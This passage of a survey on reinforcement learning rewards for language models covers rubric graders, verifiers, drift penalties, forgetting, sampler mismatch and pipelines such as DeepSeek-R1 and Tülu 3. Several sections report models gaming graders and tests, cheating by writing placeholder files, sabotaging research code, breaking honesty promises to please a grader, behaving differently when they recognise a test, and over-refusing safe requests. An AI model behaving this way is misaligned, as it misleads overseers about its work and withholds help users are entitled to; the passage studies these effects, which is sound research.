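For tasks that no program can check, some developers use a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The grader can misapply the rubric, and the rubric can leave out something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two problems. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three leading models from different companies, not used in training, graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics. On individual criteria, the panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

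At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at criteria that the grader had started to mark as met since the previous one, 25 steps earlier. They calculated how many of these all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% on both |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
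| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. By the end of the medical run, nearly two-thirds of the policy's apparent new gains were spurious. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. With the strong grader, the training reward and the panel's score rose together.

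The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it merely implied a required statement, or when it covered the general topic but missed the specific point. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. As in Zhang's experiment, there is little sign that the policy developed new kinds of exploit, but here the share of undeserved credit grew.

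The rubrics remained flawed even with a strong grader. The panel compared answers from the medical policy trained with that grader with answers from the original model. It preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness.

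The balance of the rubrics may explain the decline. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to errors or unwanted content. A policy can raise its score under such a rubric by adding material, and the trained policy wrote much longer answers that contained more false claims. The researchers did not train on a rubric with a different balance, so they have not shown that the balance caused the decline. They also had only one run per setting and no human judgments of overall quality.

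Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to detect the problem without a panel. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compute how much less likely those same answers are without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak grader, the training reward was still at or near its highest at the end of training, so it did not reveal the problem.

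### Are verifiable rewards less prone to overoptimisation?

Lambert writes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. The evidence supports this claim for checks that are narrow, cover what the developer wants and rarely accept a wrong answer. Answer-matching rules in mathematics fit this description, as the earlier error rates showed. MBPP's tests accept wrong answers much more often, but even they did no measurable damage in Zhang's short runs.

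His claim fails for checks that measure only part of the task. The train verifier made no errors in checking a train's direction, yet the policy learned to exploit it. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the policy can find an error and repeat it.

Rubric rewards should not count as evidence for Lambert's claim either. Their graders are neural networks, and the weak grader failed in much the same way as a reward model does.

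None of these experiments trained the same policy on the same task once with a reward model and once with a verifier, so they can't show how much less prone to exploitation verifiable rewards are. The experiments that used a program as the verifier also used small models, and stronger models may be better at finding gaps in the verifier. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested the same way.

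Checking a sample of accepted answers by other means can reveal the problem and help correct the training. Moya and colleagues propose using such a sample to adjust the direction of each update. They prove that, under certain conditions, this reduces reward hacking and improves correctness. It did both in contextual bandits, a simple form of reinforcement learning with one choice per episode.

### Effects outside the training tasks

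A policy that learns to exploit its scorer may also misbehave on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat and became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training made its behaviour in chats look normal, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

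The researchers gave the model the knowledge it needed to cheat, so the study shows what can follow from reward hacking but not how often normal training leads to it. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable worked well as a remedy in their experiments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports some of the same effects in open models, including an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang's wrong programs may not carry this risk, because they look like honest attempts, but that experiment did not test for it.

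A policy may also learn to prioritise its grader's approval over what users or developers want. These aims are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader.

In one experiment, two copies of a model were each trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one way of writing code and that users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy writes code the way its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents described both preferences because a helpful model told only about the grader's might assume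 that users wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied this method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints tended to follow the grader more. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
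|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the fall to 9% was the bigger change. That fall suggests that the checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded.

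The method also picked out a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted this model's behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model, gpt-oss-120b.

These results come from unfinished checkpoints, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The study also has no matching run with a human-preference reward model, which might have produced the same tendency, so it can't show which part of training was responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, but so far the o3 trend has no established cause.

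*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), a course project, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model. Olmo 3 is well suited to the test because its developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The project applied the method to these checkpoints and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in their training data and in how they were trained, so the two results could both be right. The failure still counts against the idea that any RLVR run makes a model a reward seeker.

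Longer RLVR did coincide with more frequent mentions of testing in the same family of models. The LessWrong post on Olmo found that Olmo 3.1 was about twice as likely as Olmo 3 to write that it might be taking a test. Recognising a test is different from trying to please a grader, but it can make safety tests less reliable because a model may behave better when it recognises one.

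## What verifier-based training does when the drift penalty is dropped

Many developers who train with verifiers set β to zero, which removes the penalty on drift. Thinking Machines Lab's *rl hyperparams*, a tutorial for users of the company's fine-tuning software, warns that the policy may then exploit its scorer, lose general abilities or produce repetitive answers. The verifier reduces only the first of these risks. Training on the policy's own answers does more to preserve old abilities. Some collapses in recent runs seem to come from a different kind of drift that the usual penalty doesn't measure.

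### Why developers set β to zero

Training with an answer-matching program needs the drift penalty's protection less than training with a reward model does. The penalty also slows learning, because it pulls the policy back towards its starting point at every update. Without it, developers can remove the reference model, which saves memory and computing time.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, says that the developers removed the KL term from an existing objective for the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". They report no matching run with the penalty, so the size of the gain is unknown. A reliable scorer can't be the whole explanation for their choice, because judge models produced some of the pass/fail rewards at that stage. According to Lambert, the recipes for Moonshot AI's models from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 also have no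 KL penalty, and they use no reference model.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) did try the penalty when training models to complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal, with a reward that depended only on the outcome. Their 9-billion-parameter model, which started from Qwen 3.5, improved from 21% to 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of hard command-line tasks. But runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward overall, so they dropped it from the final recipe (β = 0). They reported this comparison in June 2026 without figures and left it out of their November revision, so it is weak evidence of how much the penalty lowers reward.

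Their verifiers were also far from exact. For the revision, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to inspect all 14,601 original training tasks. It judged 76% of the verifiers too weak to confirm that the task was complete, found the answer or the tests exposed in another 11% of tasks, and found no problem in only 8%. These are one language model's judgments. The researchers then repaired most of the tasks, but the June model had trained on the original ones without a penalty and still improved from 16% to 29% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has its own tests. As with the leaky Python tests in Zhang's experiment, weak verifiers did not prevent real progress in a run of this length.

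In a light check of the trained model's benchmark attempts, the researchers found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the model accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. The researchers do not show whether training caused this behaviour or whether a drift penalty would have prevented it.

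Drift does not have to keep growing when β is zero. Lambert shows a GRPO run that started from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model and lasted about a million rollouts. The reward climbed throughout, while the KL divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated.

### What the policy forgets

Training on mathematics can damage a model's other abilities, because the same weights serve every task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) measured such damage after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty.

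For the language model, the researchers measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. A higher learning rate can increase both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but lowered scores on the old ones much more, especially when the new task was mathematics.

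Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the best predictor of forgetting under either method was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task's prompts. The often-quoted R² of 0.96 for this relationship comes from a small three-layer image classifier. The network first learned to classify handwritten digits and clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. On digits, it only had to get odd or even right, so labeling a 4 as a 2 counted as correct. Many different policies could therefore achieve perfect accuracy, as in most language tasks.

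A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in how much this network forgot about clothing, and the same kind of curve explained 71% in the language-model experiments. Both figures use KL averaged over the original model's answers, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained model's answers. In the image experiment, KL measured in the penalty's direction explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

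Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain the gap. It trains on the policy's own answers (on-policy data), and it pushes down the probability of wrong ones. The researchers separated these on the chemistry task by training with four methods:

| Method | Source of the training answers | Pushes down wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current policy | Yes | Low |
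| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | The current policy | No | Low |
| SimPO, a method related to DPO | Outside sources | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Outside sources | No | High |

Only the source of the answers made a clear difference. A further test in the image experiment showed that reinforcement learning was not essential for limiting forgetting. The task was simple enough for the researchers to calculate which set of perfectly accurate labels was closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

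This happens because a policy can only reinforce answers it already gives. As in the earlier pass/fail example, keeping only the correct answers is the smallest change that makes the policy always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients with a pass/fail reward converge to the closest perfect policy even without a drift penalty, but the proof assumes that the set of possible policies is convex, which generally isn't true for a neural network.

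In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss means the other tasks improved slightly.

| Model and new task | Gain on the new task, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Average loss on other tasks, supervised | Loss, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
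| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The GRPO runs in the table used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it left the trade-off between learning and forgetting about the same, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following, so the penalty explains little of GRPO's advantage. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little or no forgetting when the current policy wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The answers therefore don't have to come from the latest version of the policy at every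 step.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. The correlation across their models, tasks and methods was 0.52, so a linear fit on KL would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. For the smallest Llama model, GRPO on arithmetic puzzles produced a KL of 71 and no loss on other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning on instruction following produced a KL of 61 and a loss of 26 points. KL is therefore a poor substitute for testing the old abilities directly, particularly when comparing runs on different tasks.

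Both papers compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Neither includes a policy trained on a reward model. RLHF also trains on the policy's own answers, so these results give no reason to think that a verifier causes less drift or forgetting than a reward model does. On-policy training can still lead to forgetting. InstructGPT got worse at some public language tasks despite its KL penalty, and in a simplified simulation by Chen and colleagues, a policy trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from what it already did.

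Training without a penalty can also help on tasks outside the training set. After terminal training with β = 0, the model in *Tmax* improved from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME problems when it could use a terminal. These tasks use skills close to the ones it practised, so the gains are little evidence of how its writing or safety training fared. The GLM-5 developers used separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general requests, then added a final distillation stage to limit the loss of abilities from earlier stages.

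### Falling entropy

A policy can keep its old abilities and still give less varied answers. Researchers usually track variety with entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

With two answers at 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33 nats, and if one answer has all the probability it is zero. Entropy and drift can change separately. If the reference model gives two answers 90% and 10%, and training reverses these probabilities, the entropy is still 0.33 nats, but the policy has drifted 1.76 nats from the reference.

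Some loss of entropy is usually a sign of success, because a policy that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer different answers. The loss becomes a problem when the policy also stops producing correct alternatives, or when it settles on one approach before finding a better one. GRPO also has nothing to compare when the answers are identical. Runs whose entropy collapses early tend to end with lower accuracy than runs whose entropy stays steady, but this correlation doesn't establish the direction of cause.

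A small KL penalty may only slow the decline. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning* (2026) reports runs in which a 7-billion-parameter coding model was rewarded for its own confidence, with no verifier. A penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse under all four confidence rewards but did not prevent it. With one of these rewards, self-certainty, the penalty kept entropy higher and responses longer. Training with a verifier should be less damaging, because a confidence reward pushes the policy directly towards certainty. A stronger penalty might also have been more effective.

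### Does training add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 200 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the first and would have a 98% chance of solving the second, while the trained model could solve only the first. Average pass@200 therefore falls from 99% to 50%.

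Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, across several model families and algorithms. The RLVR-trained models did better than their base models when $k$ was small and worse when it was large. The base models also already produced the kind of reasoning that the trained models used. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger teacher's answers, could add new reasoning patterns.

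Success at large $k$ can come from luck as well as ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would have a 63% chance of including the right one. Luck matters less in programming, where a random program is very unlikely to pass the tests. Whether a base model "could already produce" a solution also depends on how many attempts are allowed, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. A user who gets one attempt would probably consider a rise in the success rate from one in 10,000 to nine in ten a new ability.

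Sampling limits what a policy can learn directly. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 32 answers contains a correct one only about 0.3% of the time. But training on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones, which then start to produce a training signal. After several rounds of this, the policy might solve problems it could not solve at the start. A short run on a fixed set of problems would not show this effect.

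In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers tested longer training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with more than 2,000 steps across a wide range of tasks. They reported that the trained model beat its starting model at both small and large $k$, including on some tasks where the starting model failed however many attempts it had. They used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model, so their result supports long training but not dropping the penalty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, by using a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

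Developers now choose problems near the limit of a model's ability. The GLM-5 developers selected mathematics and science problems that their previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but stronger models could. In *Tmax*, the 9-billion-parameter policy found at least one solution to roughly 60% of the prompts drawn during training. These choices make new abilities more likely, but neither report compares the trained model with its base model at large $k$.

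The findings of Yue and colleagues therefore describe many RLVR runs accurately, but they don't establish a limit on the method. They also don't show that a verifier narrows a policy more than a reward model would, since a reward model can also favour a single style of answer.

### Drift from the sampler

Training can also fail because of sampler mismatch, which is a difference, even a small and recent one, between the policy and the distribution that generated the current rollouts. Lambert writes that sampler mismatch has become the main cause of failure in training for tool use, ahead of drift from the starting model.

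Two separate effects contribute to it. The weights may have changed since the policy wrote a token, and the software that generates text may calculate slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even with identical weights. For any token, the total ratio is the product of the two:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}} \;=\; \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}} \;\times\; \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}}$$

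Here "old" marks the weights that generated the token, $\theta$ is the current weights, and "infer" and "train" mark the inference and training software. Suppose the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.020, and the training software gives it 0.024 with the same weights. Later updates raise the training software's probability to 0.030. The software difference contributes a factor of 1.2 and the updates a factor of 1.25, so the total ratio is 1.5.

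Changed weights matter most when training continues while slow rollouts finish. Ivison and colleagues allowed rollouts to lag by up to four steps. If a system loads new weights during a rollout, different policies generate different parts of it.

The software difference exists even without any delay. Inference software is built for speed, and it may round numbers or add them in a different order from the training software. These small errors can accumulate over a long rollout. If each token's log-ratio is off by about 0.01 in a random direction, the total for 10,000 tokens is typically off by about 1 nat (0.01 × √10,000), which changes the rollout's probability by a factor of 2.7. If every token's probability were off by 0.1% in the same direction, the factor would be about 22,000.

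A mismatch between the policy that generated the answers and the one being trained distorts the update, because some answers appear in the batch more often than the current policy would produce them. PPO's clip only partly protects against this. It usually compares old and new weights within the training software, so it doesn't account for differences between that software and the software that generated the answers. It also doesn't limit some large ratios. If a token has an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10, the formula takes the smaller of −10 and −1.2, which is −10, so the clip doesn't reduce the token's effect on the weights.

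*GLM-5* describes a case of software mismatch. At each token, the model's attention mechanism selects the 2,048 earlier positions that seem most relevant. Some fast implementations of this selection are not deterministic, so they can choose different positions for the same text. With these implementations, performance fell drastically within a few steps of reinforcement learning, and entropy dropped sharply. A slightly slower, deterministic implementation solved the problem. A developer who saw only the falling entropy might have blamed the reward or the missing KL penalty.

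Ivison and colleagues reduced the mismatch by using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, which removed most of the large spikes in Qwen 3.5. The older Qwen 3 had no such spikes even at lower precision, yet its training was also unstable, so rounding in that layer can't be the only cause of the instability. Instability grew once rollouts passed ten turns, and pilot experiments with fewer than five turns showed none.

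### Masking and truncated weights

Some mismatch remains after such repairs. In principle, importance weights, which Ackermann and colleagues applied to old preference pairs, can correct for it exactly. But these weights vary too much over thousands of tokens to be usable, so practical methods correct token by token and accept some bias in return for stability.

Truncated weighting puts a ceiling on each ratio. With a ceiling of 2, a token with a ratio of 10 gets a weight of 2. Masking removes the token from the update altogether. The GLM-5 developers used a masking method called IcePop in the reasoning stage, which multiplies each token's term in the objective by

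$$\mathrm{pop}(\rho) = \begin{cases}\rho & \text{if } 1/c \le \rho \le c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the software factor and $c$ = 2. A token therefore drops out if the two programs disagree about its probability by more than a factor of two. Training in this stage was entirely on-policy, so software was the main source of mismatch. For agent tasks, where rollouts arrive late, the developers instead compared the current policy directly with the probabilities recorded during generation and limited that ratio from above and below. This covers both sources of mismatch, and it avoids having to keep copies of old policies.

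Ratios can be misleading for rare tokens, since a tiny change in a small probability can produce a huge ratio. Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which Ivison and colleagues chose over GRPO, looks at the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Their limit was 0.1. The table applies each rule to the same three tokens, using the total ratio throughout for comparison:

| Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio | Weight with a ceiling of 2 | Weight with IcePop's mask | Difference, for DPPO |
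|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.01, within the limit |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.0009, within the limit |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.15, over the limit |

The rules treat the second and third tokens differently. A ratio mask discards rare tokens whose probability has barely changed in absolute terms, and some of those may be the start of a new approach. DPPO keeps them but restricts large shifts in probability between common tokens. In *Tmax*, DPPO limited the collapses that occurred with GRPO. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 also made training more stable, but neither change eliminated the instability.

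The penalty that Ivison and colleagues tried also made collapses milder, although it pulled the policy towards the starting model rather than the sampler. It may have worked by making the policy change more slowly, which would keep the current weights closer to the ones that generated delayed rollouts.

A KL penalty can also limit how far the policy moves from the one that wrote the current rollouts. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used such a penalty, with β = 0.04, in controlled experiments that trained models from scratch and so had no earlier model to use as a reference. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task, and errors increased during training. The penalty allowed each batch of rollouts to be reused for several updates, but it didn't limit total drift over the run because its target moved with the policy.

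## Training runs that use both kinds of reward

Most developers want a model that solves problems with checkable answers and handles open-ended requests well, so their training runs usually include both kinds of reward. A developer can apply each reward to its own set of prompts, add the two scores for the same answer, or train a separate model with each reward and merge the models afterwards.

### DeepSeek-R1: rules first, reward models last

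DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards alone. A response earned reward for a correct answer and, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. *DeepSeek-R1* says the developers kept neural reward models out of this training because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of compute and complicated the pipeline.

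R1-Zero reasoned well, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and took four steps:

1. The developers fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked solutions. R1-Zero had produced them, and people and a language model had rewritten them in a more conversational style.
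2. They ran reinforcement learning with the rules, plus a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.
3. They selected good answers from the resulting model, added examples of writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the mixture.
4. They ran reinforcement learning again, with rules for reasoning prompts and reward models for general prompts. This stage took 1,700 steps, and the reward models were in use only for the last 400.

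The language reward in step 2 is a rule based on readers' preferences rather than correctness. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

Step 4 used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The developers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs, but the preferences came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. They kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. They trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, so it was a classifier with a natural threshold for passing an answer, which a preference model lacks. The safety model evaluated the whole response, whereas the helpfulness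 model evaluated only the part after the reasoning.

DeepSeek tested the model after each step. IF-Eval uses a program to check whether answers follow precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge answers to general requests.

| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with rules only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 1444 |
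| Dev1 | Step 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 1534 |
| Dev2 | Step 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 1687 |
| Dev3 | Step 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 1746 |
| R1 | Step 4 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 2029 |

Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards in step 2 raised the AIME score by 15 points and barely changed IF-Eval. Step 4 raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and AIME by only 1.7. The reward models probably account for much of the AlpacaEval gain, but DeepSeek reports no version of step 4 without them. Part of the gain may also come from learning to write answers that language-model judges score highly. DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using the judging format of ArenaHard, a similar test on which R1 improved from 75.6 to 92.3.

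DeepSeek used the reward models for only 400 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The final model's Codeforces rating rose, so the short stage, in which rules still rewarded correct code, avoided that damage.

### Adding the scores together

Tülu 3 used the two sources in the opposite order. The developers first trained on preference pairs with DPO, then ran PPO with verifiers on about 30,000 prompts. During development, they also tried combining the two rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained at six strengths of KL penalty, either with the verifier's reward alone or with a reward model's score added to it. *Tülu 3* (2024) reports that the verifier's reward alone gave better results on GSM8K, and that adding the score made the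 average across all benchmarks noisier. It plots these results without giving exact figures.

One likely reason is that the verifier already measured everything the developers wanted from a GSM8K answer. Two correct answers earn the same 10 points from the verifier, so any difference in reward between them comes from the reward model. Part of the training then rewards differences in style that don't affect correctness.

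Starting PPO's critic from a general reward model gave better results than starting it from the DPO model.

The verifier stage raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH, but the model's average on six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the average across all benchmarks rose only from 75.9 to 76.0.

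Adding the two scores together worked better for OpenAI, whose rules covered something the reward model had not learned. Mu and colleagues started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, which gave similar scores to ideal refusals, bad refusals and harmful answers. They then wrote true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "Response contains a short apology," and rules for which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. The ideal response is a brief refusal for a hate speech request, a sympathetic refusal for a request for self-harm methods, and help for a harmless request.

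A language model grades each proposition, and the grades go into a weighted sum:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $w_i$ is a weight, and $\phi_i$ is usually the grader's probability that proposition $i$ is true, though a few terms measure how well the answer fits a whole category, such as "ideal". Using probabilities works better than asking the grader for a number. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model asked to score answers from 0 to 1 nearly always gave 0, 0.5 or 1. Comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave finer distinctions.

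To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The loss for each pair is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the reward model gives a brief refusal 0.9 and a preachy one 1.4. The grader thinks an apology is present with probability 0.95 in the first and 0.90 in the second, and judgmental language with probability 0.05 and 0.90. With a weight of 0.6 for apologies and −2 for judgmental language, the brief refusal's total is 0.9 + 0.57 − 0.10 = 1.37 and the preachy one's is 1.4 + 0.54 − 1.80 = 0.14. The gap is 1.23, so the loss is zero. Each type of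 request has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in minutes.

The researchers compared three policies in a blind evaluation in which members of their own team judged the answers:

| Reward during training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Reward model that also learned from human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
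| Reward model for helpfulness plus the rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance and needed only 518 hand-labelled answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. The comparison with human labels depends on how well the researchers collected them. The first policy trained on those labels refused every safe request in the evaluation because the data contained too few needless refusals with low ratings. The researchers corrected the data before the run in the table.

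A further test used only the rules on safety-related prompts, without the reward model's score. The policy then refused slightly more safe requests, so the reward model had still been contributing something on those prompts. In the Tülu 3 experiment, by contrast, the verifier already covered the whole goal.

### Rubrics and written judgements

A rubric extends OpenAI's approach to other kinds of quality. The grader in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) receives one rubric item at a time, with worked examples, the conversation and the response. It must write down its reasoning, citing evidence from the response, before choosing a level on a numbered scale. Each item measures either a good trait or a bad one.

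Like checking programs, rubrics have incomplete criteria, and like reward models, they rely on a grader that the policy can fool. Mahmoud and colleagues observed both weaknesses.

A generative reward model also writes a judgement before giving a score, but it doesn't need a list of criteria. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

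1. The policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems.
2. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the answers as correct or incorrect.
3. The judge wrote its reasoning about an answer and then gave a score. It earned 1 if the score matched the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updated it.

A reward model can be trained with a verifier that checks its judgments against another model's labels. The reward model can then score new answers with or without a reference answer, but any systematic mistakes in the labels can carry over to it.

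The judge is also as sensitive to its training data as an ordinary reward model. A policy trained with the judge above averaged 43.4% on five mathematics competitions. When the judge learned from answers by a Llama model or a larger Qwen model instead, the policy averaged 41.1% and 40.4% respectively. With an untrained judge of the same size, it averaged 41.9%, so training the judge on other models' answers was slightly worse than not training it. The differences are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that scorers work best on answers like those they learned from.

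Written judgements also take more computing than a single score. For open-ended requests, Aggarwal and colleagues had the judge compare rollouts in pairs, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first one. With eight rollouts per prompt, comparing every pair takes 56 judgements. Choosing one rollout at random and comparing the other seven with it takes 14.

### Separate specialists, then one model

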